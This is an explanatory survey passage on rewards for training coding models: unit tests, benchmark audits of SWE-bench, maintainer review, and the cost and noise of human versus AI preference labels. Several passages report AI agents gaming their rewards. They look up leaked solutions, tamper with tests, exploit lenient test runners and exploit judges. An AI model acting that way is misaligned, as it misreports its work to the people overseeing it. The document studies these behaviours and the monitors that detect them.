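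Under all-or-nothing scoring, the policy also learns nothing from a task if every attempt passes, so developers look for tasks that it solves only some of the time. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes finding them by measuring how much the reward varies over repeated attempts.

### From single functions to whole projects

In 2017, a system called Seq2SQL learned to write database queries by running each query and using the result as its reward. *CodeRL* (2022), from Salesforce, applied reinforcement learning with tests to general programming problems. It trained a second network, the critic, to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash while running, fail a test or pass.

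*Salesforce's CodeRL Achieves SOTA Code Generation Results With Strong Zero-Shot Transfer Capabilities* (He, 2022) reports that CodeRL set a new record on APPS, a set of programming problems, by solving 2.69% of them on the first attempt and 20.98% within 1,000 attempts. At a 2.69% success rate, at least 80% of groups of eight programs would contain no correct one, so comparing passes with failures within each group would have taught the model little. Such comparisons became more practical as models improved.

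Training also needed more tests. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) notes that tests are much harder to obtain than code, and describes a way to generate them automatically. Training on the generated tests improved a code model by up to 9.9% and beat CodeRL and standard PPO by up to 4.3%.

Developers now train agents on whole software projects. The agent gets a copy of a project and a description of a problem, edits the code over many steps, and earns its reward when hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark with this format. One set fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other passes before and after a correct fix, so a failure means the agent has broken something else.

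Tests have several advantages over preference labels as a training signal. Nobody has to read each attempt, so the method scales, as Gui notes. A test's verdict doesn't depend on comments, the order of the programs or which model wrote them. It also stays the same as the policy changes, whereas a learned reward model can become outdated. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) argues that most coding tasks suit training with tests, not only the contest problems that earlier work focused on.

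### What tests cost

Tests for a short function run quickly. NVIDIA's reward model scored about 110,000 responses in the training run described earlier. Testing that many programs, at a tenth of a second each, would take about three hours on one processor.

The scripts that Dutta and colleagues wanted to improve were far more demanding to run, because each had to download an AI model, load it into memory and run it. If that took two minutes per script, 110,000 runs would take about 3,700 machine-hours. Because running scripts takes so much machine time, the researchers did it only to evaluate the finished models, which requires far fewer runs than training.

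Agents add to the cost because they take many steps before there is anything to test. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning in which the average number of steps per attempt rose from 50 to 130.

Building the environment, meaning the project, the software it needs and the tests, is a separate expense. *ProgramGym* (2026) used AI to build 1,648 tasks in which an agent has to recreate an open-source program from scratch. This took 136.77 billion tokens, or about 83 million per task. At the input prices for Composer 2.5 given earlier, that would be about $41 per task with the standard version and $249 with the fast one. The true cost could differ considerably, since output tokens cost five times as much and the builders may have paid other prices. Still, $41 is less than the $75 estimated earlier for one usable human label, and an environment can score any number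 of attempts.

Environments built by experts cost much more. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cognition benchmark for which experienced open-source developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At $60 an hour, that is more than $2,400 per task before review.

Some automatic rewards use fewer resources because they check a program without running it. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares execution-based rewards with rewards for format, valid syntax, passing static checks (automatic analysis of the source code) and similarity to a reference solution. For one model, rewarding format alone left its HumanEval score at 88.4% and lowered its HumanEval+ score from 84.1% to 81.1%.

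### Weak tests and narrow tests

Weak tests accept faulty programs. A common measure of test strength is coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. *ProgramGym* averages 404 tests per task, with a mean coverage of 73%. But the four-item test of `chunk` runs every line of program A and still misses the bug, because coverage doesn't measure missing code.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes another check, in which a reference solution must earn the full reward and the unchanged starting project must earn nothing. The four-item test would pass this check too, because program B succeeds and an empty file fails. To find such gaps, the developers working with Lu and colleagues write wrong or incomplete solutions and try to get them accepted. They also write valid solutions that differ from the reference to see whether the tests are too strict.

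Strictness was the main problem in OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from real Python projects. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out in 2024. OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

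- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not ask for. One problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a function, but its description covered only one of them.
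- The other 5.1% had various flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, where flawed tests are likely to be concentrated. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

Narrow tests can also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. Using tests like these as a training reward would penalise a policy for correct solutions and reward it for recalling or guessing the expected names.

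OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The audit also found weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Weak tests were the engineers' most common diagnosis for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents and a researcher. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable or too narrowly tested.

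Benchmarks get more scrutiny than most training data. Training environments often come from the same kinds of public projects as benchmarks, so their tests probably have at least as many faults unless developers check them carefully.

### Passing without solving the problem

Even good tests measure only whether the final code passes, not how the agent produced it. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The models had no internet access, and Gui had removed any trace of the solutions from the projects. Nearly every model still tried at some point to find an existing solution instead of working one out. Attempts were more common on harder tasks, and models differed in how often and how persistently they tried. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, was flagged for this on only one task, and Gui considers its behaviour there ordinary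 engineering.

Gui believes the models learned this in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but the study tested finished models and did not observe their training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Training four models with an exploitable test runner raised their reported pass rates above those from a stricter one.

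Developers can limit the problem by isolating the environment and reviewing how an agent reached its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version of Cognition's benchmark gives zero to runs flagged for consulting online sources that contain the solution.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, decide whether to merge a proposed change into it. They consider whether the change works and whether other people will be able to understand and extend it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how far their decisions differ from test results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. All but 31 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written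 the changes.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

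Some of the rejected changes were poorly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, and better tests could have caught those. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted only slightly more often than those of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality.

METR's figures probably understate what the agents could achieve, because the agents could not revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which would normally count against a change.

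The study found little sign of tests being too strict. Maintainers reviewed the 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which looked at problems that a strong model often failed. The study's sample is also small, so the true share of problems with a wrongly rejected solution could be as high as 19%.

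### Writing a maintainer's judgement down

FrontierCode tries to make more of this judgement checkable. The maintainers who write its tasks also write the criteria for accepting a solution, and Lu and colleagues describe several ways to apply them:

| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs tests, which a language model can adapt to a solution's own names and wording |
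| No damage to existing code, clean build and style | Runs the project's own checks |
| Useful tests written by the agent | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Limited scope | Restricts which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a language model's review |
| Code quality | Has a language model review the change against the maintainer's written criteria |

Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would require before merging. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

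One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same either way, so a test that compares output can't detect the difference. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker.

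Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, more blockers and more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. These scores are not acceptance rates, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on other criteria. The share of solutions without a blocking fault is therefore at least as high as the score.

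Moving to version 2.0 lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 54.6% to 45.5% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 43.9% to 19.3%. The new version is harder in several ways, so code quality alone can't explain the drop.

In FrontierCode, a person sets the criteria for each task once, and software and a language model then apply them to every solution, so the method doesn't fit neatly into either RLHF or RLAIF. The same method could supply a training reward, although the quality of the language model's judgements would still matter for criteria that no test covers.

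### What is left for preference labels

If tests can settle whether code works, the choice between human and AI labels should matter mostly for readability, design and fit with a project. Security needs both tests and judgement, because a test can check for a known attack but not for one nobody has thought of. Published training reports broadly support this division. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, test results are the main reward. Other rewards discourage repetition and garbled text, and an agent loses marks on a rubric if it doesn't run the relevant existing tests after a fix. The reports on Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 and SWE-1.5 also describe combining tests with AI judges or rubrics.

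Developers still have to stop the judgement of quality from outweighing correctness. One method, Posterior-GRPO, counts preference rewards only for programs that run successfully, as *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* explains. A simple version of this rule is

$$R = t\,(1 + w\,q)$$

where *t* is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is the judge's quality score and *w* is its weight. Program A gets nothing, however readable it is. If the two rewards were simply added, a group in which every program failed would still differ in *q*, and GRPO would reinforce the best-looking broken program. With the rule above, such a group teaches nothing. When every program passes, *q* gives the policy something to learn from where the tests no longer can.

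In practice, the division between testing for correctness and judging taste is less clear. Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions, which reflect both. Researchers also use AI judges for correctness where tests are missing or impractical to run, as Dutta and colleagues did.

AI judgement can also enter through the tests. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes how models write several candidate tests for each task and a majority vote selects those with the most agreement, with no human annotation. The expected answer in such a test is a model's opinion of what the program should do. If most votes favour dropping an incomplete last group, the wrong test is kept, and training rewards program A and penalises program B every time.

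## When cheap labels can replace good ones, and how to mix them

At the prices Liu and colleagues estimated for CodePrefBench, $6,100 would buy either 1,000 majority verdicts from three developers or about 100,000 labels from Llama-3.1-405B. The developers are better at judging correctness, but mistakes can average out across the hundred or so model labels that cost as much as one majority verdict. Whether they do depends on how accurate each label is and whether the mistakes are random.

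### How much a noisy label is worth

Take a habit such as checking a function's inputs before using them. Suppose that error-free labels would favour programs with this habit in a share ½ + δ of comparisons with similar programs. By the earlier formula for random errors, a labeller with accuracy *p* would favour them in a share

$$\tfrac12+(2p-1)\,\delta$$

The mistakes shrink the visible effect by a factor of 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for a coin toss. With *n* labels, chance typically moves the measured share by about 1/(2√*n*), as long as δ is small. Dividing the effect by this chance error gives

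$$\frac{(2p-1)\,\delta}{1/(2\sqrt{n})}=2\delta\sqrt{n\,(2p-1)^2}$$

Two sets of labels therefore reveal the effect equally well if *n*(2*p* − 1)² is the same for both, so the information in each label is proportional to (2*p* − 1)². For correctness, (2*p* − 1)² is 0.698², or 0.487, for the developers and 0.378², or 0.143, for Llama-3.1-405B. About 3.4 of the model's labels therefore carry as much information as one of the developers'. Since each of the model's labels costs a hundredth as much, the same money buys about 29 times as much information.

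| Quality | Developers' accuracy | Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy | AI labels equal to one developer label | AI information per dollar, relative to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 68.9% | 3.4 | 29 |
| Speed | 74.9% | 78.3% | 0.8 | 129 |
| Security | 59.7% | 99.0% | 0.04 | 2,550 |

Ties count as half correct in these accuracies. If a project drops tied pairs instead, the model's advantage falls to about 25 for correctness and 670 for security.

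If δ is 5 percentage points, error-free labels would favour the habit 55% of the time, the developers' labels 53.5% and the model's 51.9%. The margin of error becomes as small as the effect after about 790 developer labels, which cost $4,800, or 2,700 model labels, which cost $160. Taken literally, the formula implies that a model at a hundredth of the price would need an accuracy of only 53.5%, barely better than chance, to match the developers per dollar spent.

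*The Verification Horizon* gives an example of weak individual judgements producing a good overall ranking. Two AI judges used checklists to score web pages from eight models on 671 tasks. They agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons, which is low even if some comparisons could end in a tie. Yet their overall rankings of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 and 0.905. Eight models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the individual disagreements clearly did not prevent the overall rankings from being similar.

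### Errors that more labels cannot remove

The result changes if the labeller also leans slightly towards programs without the habit, perhaps because they are shorter. Let this bias shift the share by *b*:

$$\tfrac12+(2p-1)\,\delta-b$$

A bias of 3 points lowers the rate at which the model favours the habit from 51.9% to 48.9%. After 2,700 labels, the margin of error is about 1.9 points and the result looks inconclusive. After 270,000 labels, which cost about $16,000, the margin is 0.2 points and the project can be confident in the wrong answer. The same bias would leave the developers at 50.5%, which is still just above half and so gives the right answer. Random mistakes make a labeller more vulnerable to bias because they shrink the true effect without shrinking the bias.

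Chance and bias contribute equally to the error when 1/(2√*n*) equals *b*, or

$$n=\frac{1}{4b^2}$$

For a bias of 3 points, that is about 280 labels, and for a bias of 1 point it is 2,500. Beyond that number, reducing the labels' bias helps much more than reducing their cost. Developers have biases too, but the biases of 18 developers partly cancel, while a project that uses one model for every label gets that model's biases throughout the dataset.

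*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises most evaluation pipelines for treating a judge's output as the truth or applying rough fixes, such as combining several prompts. It instead proposes adjusting the result using the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance, with separate rates for different kinds of output if necessary. Estimating those rates requires some trustworthy labels.

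A judge can reduce the number of trustworthy labels a project needs. But in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce that number by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were smaller still. The theorem applies to measuring a model's performance, not to how well a policy trained on such labels would do. But a company whose labelling model is no stronger than its policy would face this limit whenever it used that model to check the policy's progress.

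### The same calculation with newer judges

The accuracies in the table date from 2024. For small current models, the accuracy derived earlier from Farrag's test is roughly 94%, so one AI label carries as much information as about 1.6 three-developer labels. At late-2026 prices, a dollar spent on the model buys more than 1,200 times as much information as a dollar spent on developers. The 1.6 is approximate because the two accuracies come from different tests, but no plausible correction would reverse the conclusion for short functions with random errors.

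Stronger judges also make a large difference on harder problems. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2025) builds its test from difficult tasks because more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) lists accuracies of 59.5% for GPT-4o, 92.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 100% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. By the formula, one label from DeepSeek-R1 is worth about 20 from GPT-4o. The percentages are all consistent with a set of only 42 pairs, and at that size a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

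Further gains in accuracy are worth less. Even a perfect labeller would provide only about twice as much information per label as the three developers did on correctness. On short functions, random mistakes are no longer a good reason to prefer human labels, and the choice depends mainly on which labeller has the less harmful biases.

### Longer code and stronger models

The Qwen Team argues that a good training signal must be cheap enough to produce at scale, reflect what the user wants and be hard for the policy to exploit. Most signals have two of these properties. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are cheap and cover more, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert review is hard to scale and can also be exploited, though the team regards scale as its only weakness. Wen and colleagues' reviewers approved more wrong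 programs after the model was trained than before.

Human labelling takes longer as programs grow. Developers needed 7.8 minutes for each short pair in CodePrefBench. OpenAI contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one answer containing code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Even at the CodePrefBench pace, having three developers label each of the 26 million pairs in the Skywork dataset described below would take about 10 million hours, or 5,000 people working full time for a year.

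Hiring more annotators does not always help, because fewer people can judge harder code. OpenAI's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, but McAleese and colleagues found that they sometimes did not know a particular library well enough. A company can pay more to attract specialists, but it then competes for people who could be writing the code instead.

AI judges stay cheap on long agent runs, but their accuracy there is much less certain than on short functions. *Before the Rollout Ends* compares several judges for such runs, including SWE-RM, which predicts from a finished run whether it solved the task, and an OpenHands critic, which predicts the final reward before the run ends. Both learned from the results of tests or other automatic checks, so they can reproduce errors in those checks and add new ones.

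The cost of producing runs also weakens the case for many cheap labels. A model tends to repeat its mistake when asked about the same pair again, so the 3.4 model labels needed to match one judgment from three developers require nearly 3.4 different pairs. By the earlier estimates, comparing two runs costs $180 with three developers and $1.35 with a model. At those prices, the model's labels would provide 39 times as much information per dollar if the accuracies for short functions also held for long runs, which nobody has shown. If each pair of runs also costs $8.28 to produce, the advantage falls to less than 6 times. *Before the Rollout Ends* reduces the cost of runs by stopping each one after 40 steps and training on rubric scores for the unfinished work.

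Stronger policies make judging harder even when the programs stay short, as the CodeJudgeBench results showed. A company with the best coding model has no stronger model to use as a judge, so it has to give the judge something the policy lacked, such as tests, more computing time or human corrections.

Tests need no stronger model to run them, but longer programs have more behaviour for them to cover.

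### Pooling the labels

The simplest way to mix human and AI labels is to put them in one dataset. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries and found no benefit. The policy trained on both kinds of label beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained only on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and people liked the two policies equally in a direct comparison.

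The calculation above suggests a reason. The dataset had about 92,000 pairs with human labels, so chance errors were probably already small. Adding AI labels could reduce them further, but it could not remove the biases the human labellers shared, and it added the labelling model's own biases. Pooling should help more when human labels are scarce, or when the two sources make opposite mistakes.

### Human labels as a guide for AI labels

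Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI used a small set of human labels to improve a much larger set of AI labels. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs on many subjects, including code, and kept 26 million to train reward models.

In the first stage, people checked pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models, and for code they had a model run the program, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled other pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. They then looked for new pairs similar to those it had judged badly, using a simple rule:

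$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } P\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8\,(1-P)\rceil & \text{if } P>0.5\end{cases}$$

Here *P* is the probability the reward model gave to the human's choice, and *k* is the maximum number of similar pairs to fetch. The method fetches up to eight new pairs for a mistake, up to three for a correct answer with a probability of 0.7, and only one for a correct answer with a probability of 0.95. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

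The second stage used no new human labels. A pair needed no new label if the reward model's preference matched its existing one. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again, still with human-labelled examples in the prompt. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another filter.

The researchers measured how much each part helped in a single round, using reward models' average scores on several benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people added 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over giving them none. A few human labels can therefore improve many AI labels, though not to the level of direct human checking.

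In a separate comparison, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Adding a language model's notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, which included outside tools, raised it to 3.2. The 0.4-point gain could be due to differences between the sets of pairs, which alone could change scores by up to 0.6 points. Most of the gain from human labels in this experiment depended on the help people had from machines.

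In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. But a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. These reward models were tested mostly on general benchmarks, so the results don't show how much a code policy would gain.

### Sending doubtful pairs to people

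Another way to save human labour is to have people check only the AI labels that are likely to be wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of responses, then trained a reward model on the labels. For each pair, they calculated how much higher the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice than the other response.

Xu and colleagues kept labels with a large positive gap because they fit the patterns the reward model had learned from the rest of the data. They reversed labels with a large negative gap, which contradicted those patterns, without human review. People labelled pairs with smaller negative gaps. The researchers left out some of the remaining doubtful pairs, repeated the human labels several times in the data so that the far more numerous AI labels would not outweigh them, and trained a new reward model. They did this for up to five rounds.

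| | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o's accuracy | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model's accuracy after routing | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy's win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Policy's win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Policy's win rate, routed human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Policy's win rate, human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

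The win rates are against the model before preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Routing did better than labelling every pair by hand. Xu and colleagues attribute this to leaving out noisy pairs. Repeating the rounds without human labels brought almost no improvement.

The accuracies are surprisingly high. Lee and colleagues' reward model, trained only on human labels, reached just 79.3% on summaries, so the labels in this experiment may have been unusually consistent. Routing would probably save less where people disagree more, as they do about code comments.

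For 10,000 pairs of short programs, labelling 6% by hand would cost about $14,000 at the late-2026 prices, compared with $234,000 for labelling them all. Nobody has shown that 6% is enough for code. If the labelling model consistently rates commented programs higher, the reward model learns this as a strong pattern. Pairs mislabelled for this reason then look safe, and the method may reverse correct labels that favour an uncommented program. Xu and colleagues had people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from those that looked safest, which would catch only a gross mismatch. A random sample of confident labels, checked with tests where possible, would be a better safeguard.

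### Critics that help reviewers

A person can also judge every program with a model's help. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on specific lines. For program A, a useful comment would quote the return statement and point out that the function returns without storing the last, incomplete group. The reviewer could check this with one test.

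To get training examples with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They made sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these rankings in RLHF to train CriticGPT, which was meant to help with human feedback.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. On mistakes that ChatGPT made naturally, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its comments and could edit or delete them wrote more complete critiques than unaided contractors, and invented fewer bugs than the model did alone.

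OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critique did so in 6%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT flagged a problem, and the 6% was not limited to such answers. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism.

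McAleese and colleagues did not train a code policy on the improved labels, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases. Replacing random mistakes with such biases would be harmful under the formula above, since even a small shared bias can outweigh many random mistakes. The programs in their study were also short, and none were multi-file projects.

### Tests proposed by a model

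Tests give the judge evidence that doesn't depend on trusting a critic's argument, but it is hard to choose the few that matter. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) introduces a two-agent game for choosing them. The first agent proposes a set of tests for comparing two programs, and the second may add more. A judge decides which program is better, once with the original tests and once with the additions included. If the added tests change the decision, the second agent receives a bonus and the first is penalized.

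Let *S* be 1 minus the number of tests divided by the maximum allowed. The first agent's reward is

$$2S_1-S_2-4c$$

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores for the first and second sets, and *c* is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it didn't. The second agent's reward is the exact opposite. Suppose the limit is 20 tests and the first agent proposes only the four-item test for `chunk`. Both programs pass, so the judge might choose A. The second agent adds the five-item test, the judge switches to B, and the first agent gets 2 × 0.95 − 0.90 − 4, or −3. If the first agent had proposed only the five-item test, nothing could have changed the decision and its reward would have been 0.95.

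Hudson and colleagues prove that rewarding a single agent cannot reliably produce this behaviour. An agent that leaves out an important test gets the same reward as one that has nothing important to add, because the judge never sees the omitted test.

In their experiment with short Python problems, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests and Claude Sonnet 5 chose between two programs without seeing the code. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Strongly worded requests for brevity reduced this to just under two, but the judge then made more mistakes. Prompts that described the game led to higher accuracy with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did. Only the first agent, Claude Opus 5, played the game, so it was responding to a description of the rewards.

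Training open models with a version of the game reduced the number of tests for six of the eight, and accuracy fell significantly for only one. Medium-sized models benefited most. The judges were all language models, so the experiment does not show how much time the tests would save a human reviewer. It also did not include training a code policy on the resulting choices.

### What developers use

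Some training recipes avoid preference labels. *CodeMidas* (2026) trains coding agents with GRPO on automatically generated tests, without a reward model or learned judge. *The Verification Horizon* describes a broader mix of training signals for Qwen's models, with a different main signal for each kind of work.

For repairs to existing projects, the main reward comes from tests. An AI judge first explores each task's project and checks whether the task description is clear and whether the tests match it. On a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, the judge's best scores were about 95 out of 100 for the first check and 81 for the second. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. The judge examines each task once, however many attempts the policy makes, so even an expensive judge adds little to the cost of training.

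The Qwen Team also uses a monitor to look for agents that pass by looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. An AI reviewer regularly searches recent runs for new tricks to add to the monitor's list, and training penalises runs that match the list. Over three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of tasks that agents passed with a flagged trick fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Adding the two shares gives a total pass rate of about 69% without the monitor and 61% with it, so a team that looked only at test results would have chosen the worse model. Because the same monitor defines which runs count as clean, the 60.53% could include runs that used tricks it does not recognise.

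For web pages, the policy learns from a judge that operates the page in a browser. In one experiment, the team generated four pages per task, used the judge to select which to train on, and raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. For very long tasks, an agent checks the finished project against its specification. Training on the examples it selected worked better than training on a random selection.

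The most direct source of human judgement is conversations between Qwen's coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. An AI judge went through 535,737 exchanges and labelled each engineer's reply as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous work. It had to cite the engineer's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt, and it also recorded whether a complaint was fair. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, since people usually move on to the next request when the code works.

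The engineers supplied these judgements during their normal work, and the AI judge only had to interpret what they had written. The team chose not to train a reward model on this feedback because a policy could learn to exploit differences between that model and real users. It trained the policy directly on the labelled exchanges and reports improvements on five internal benchmarks, including one of 13.3 percentage points.
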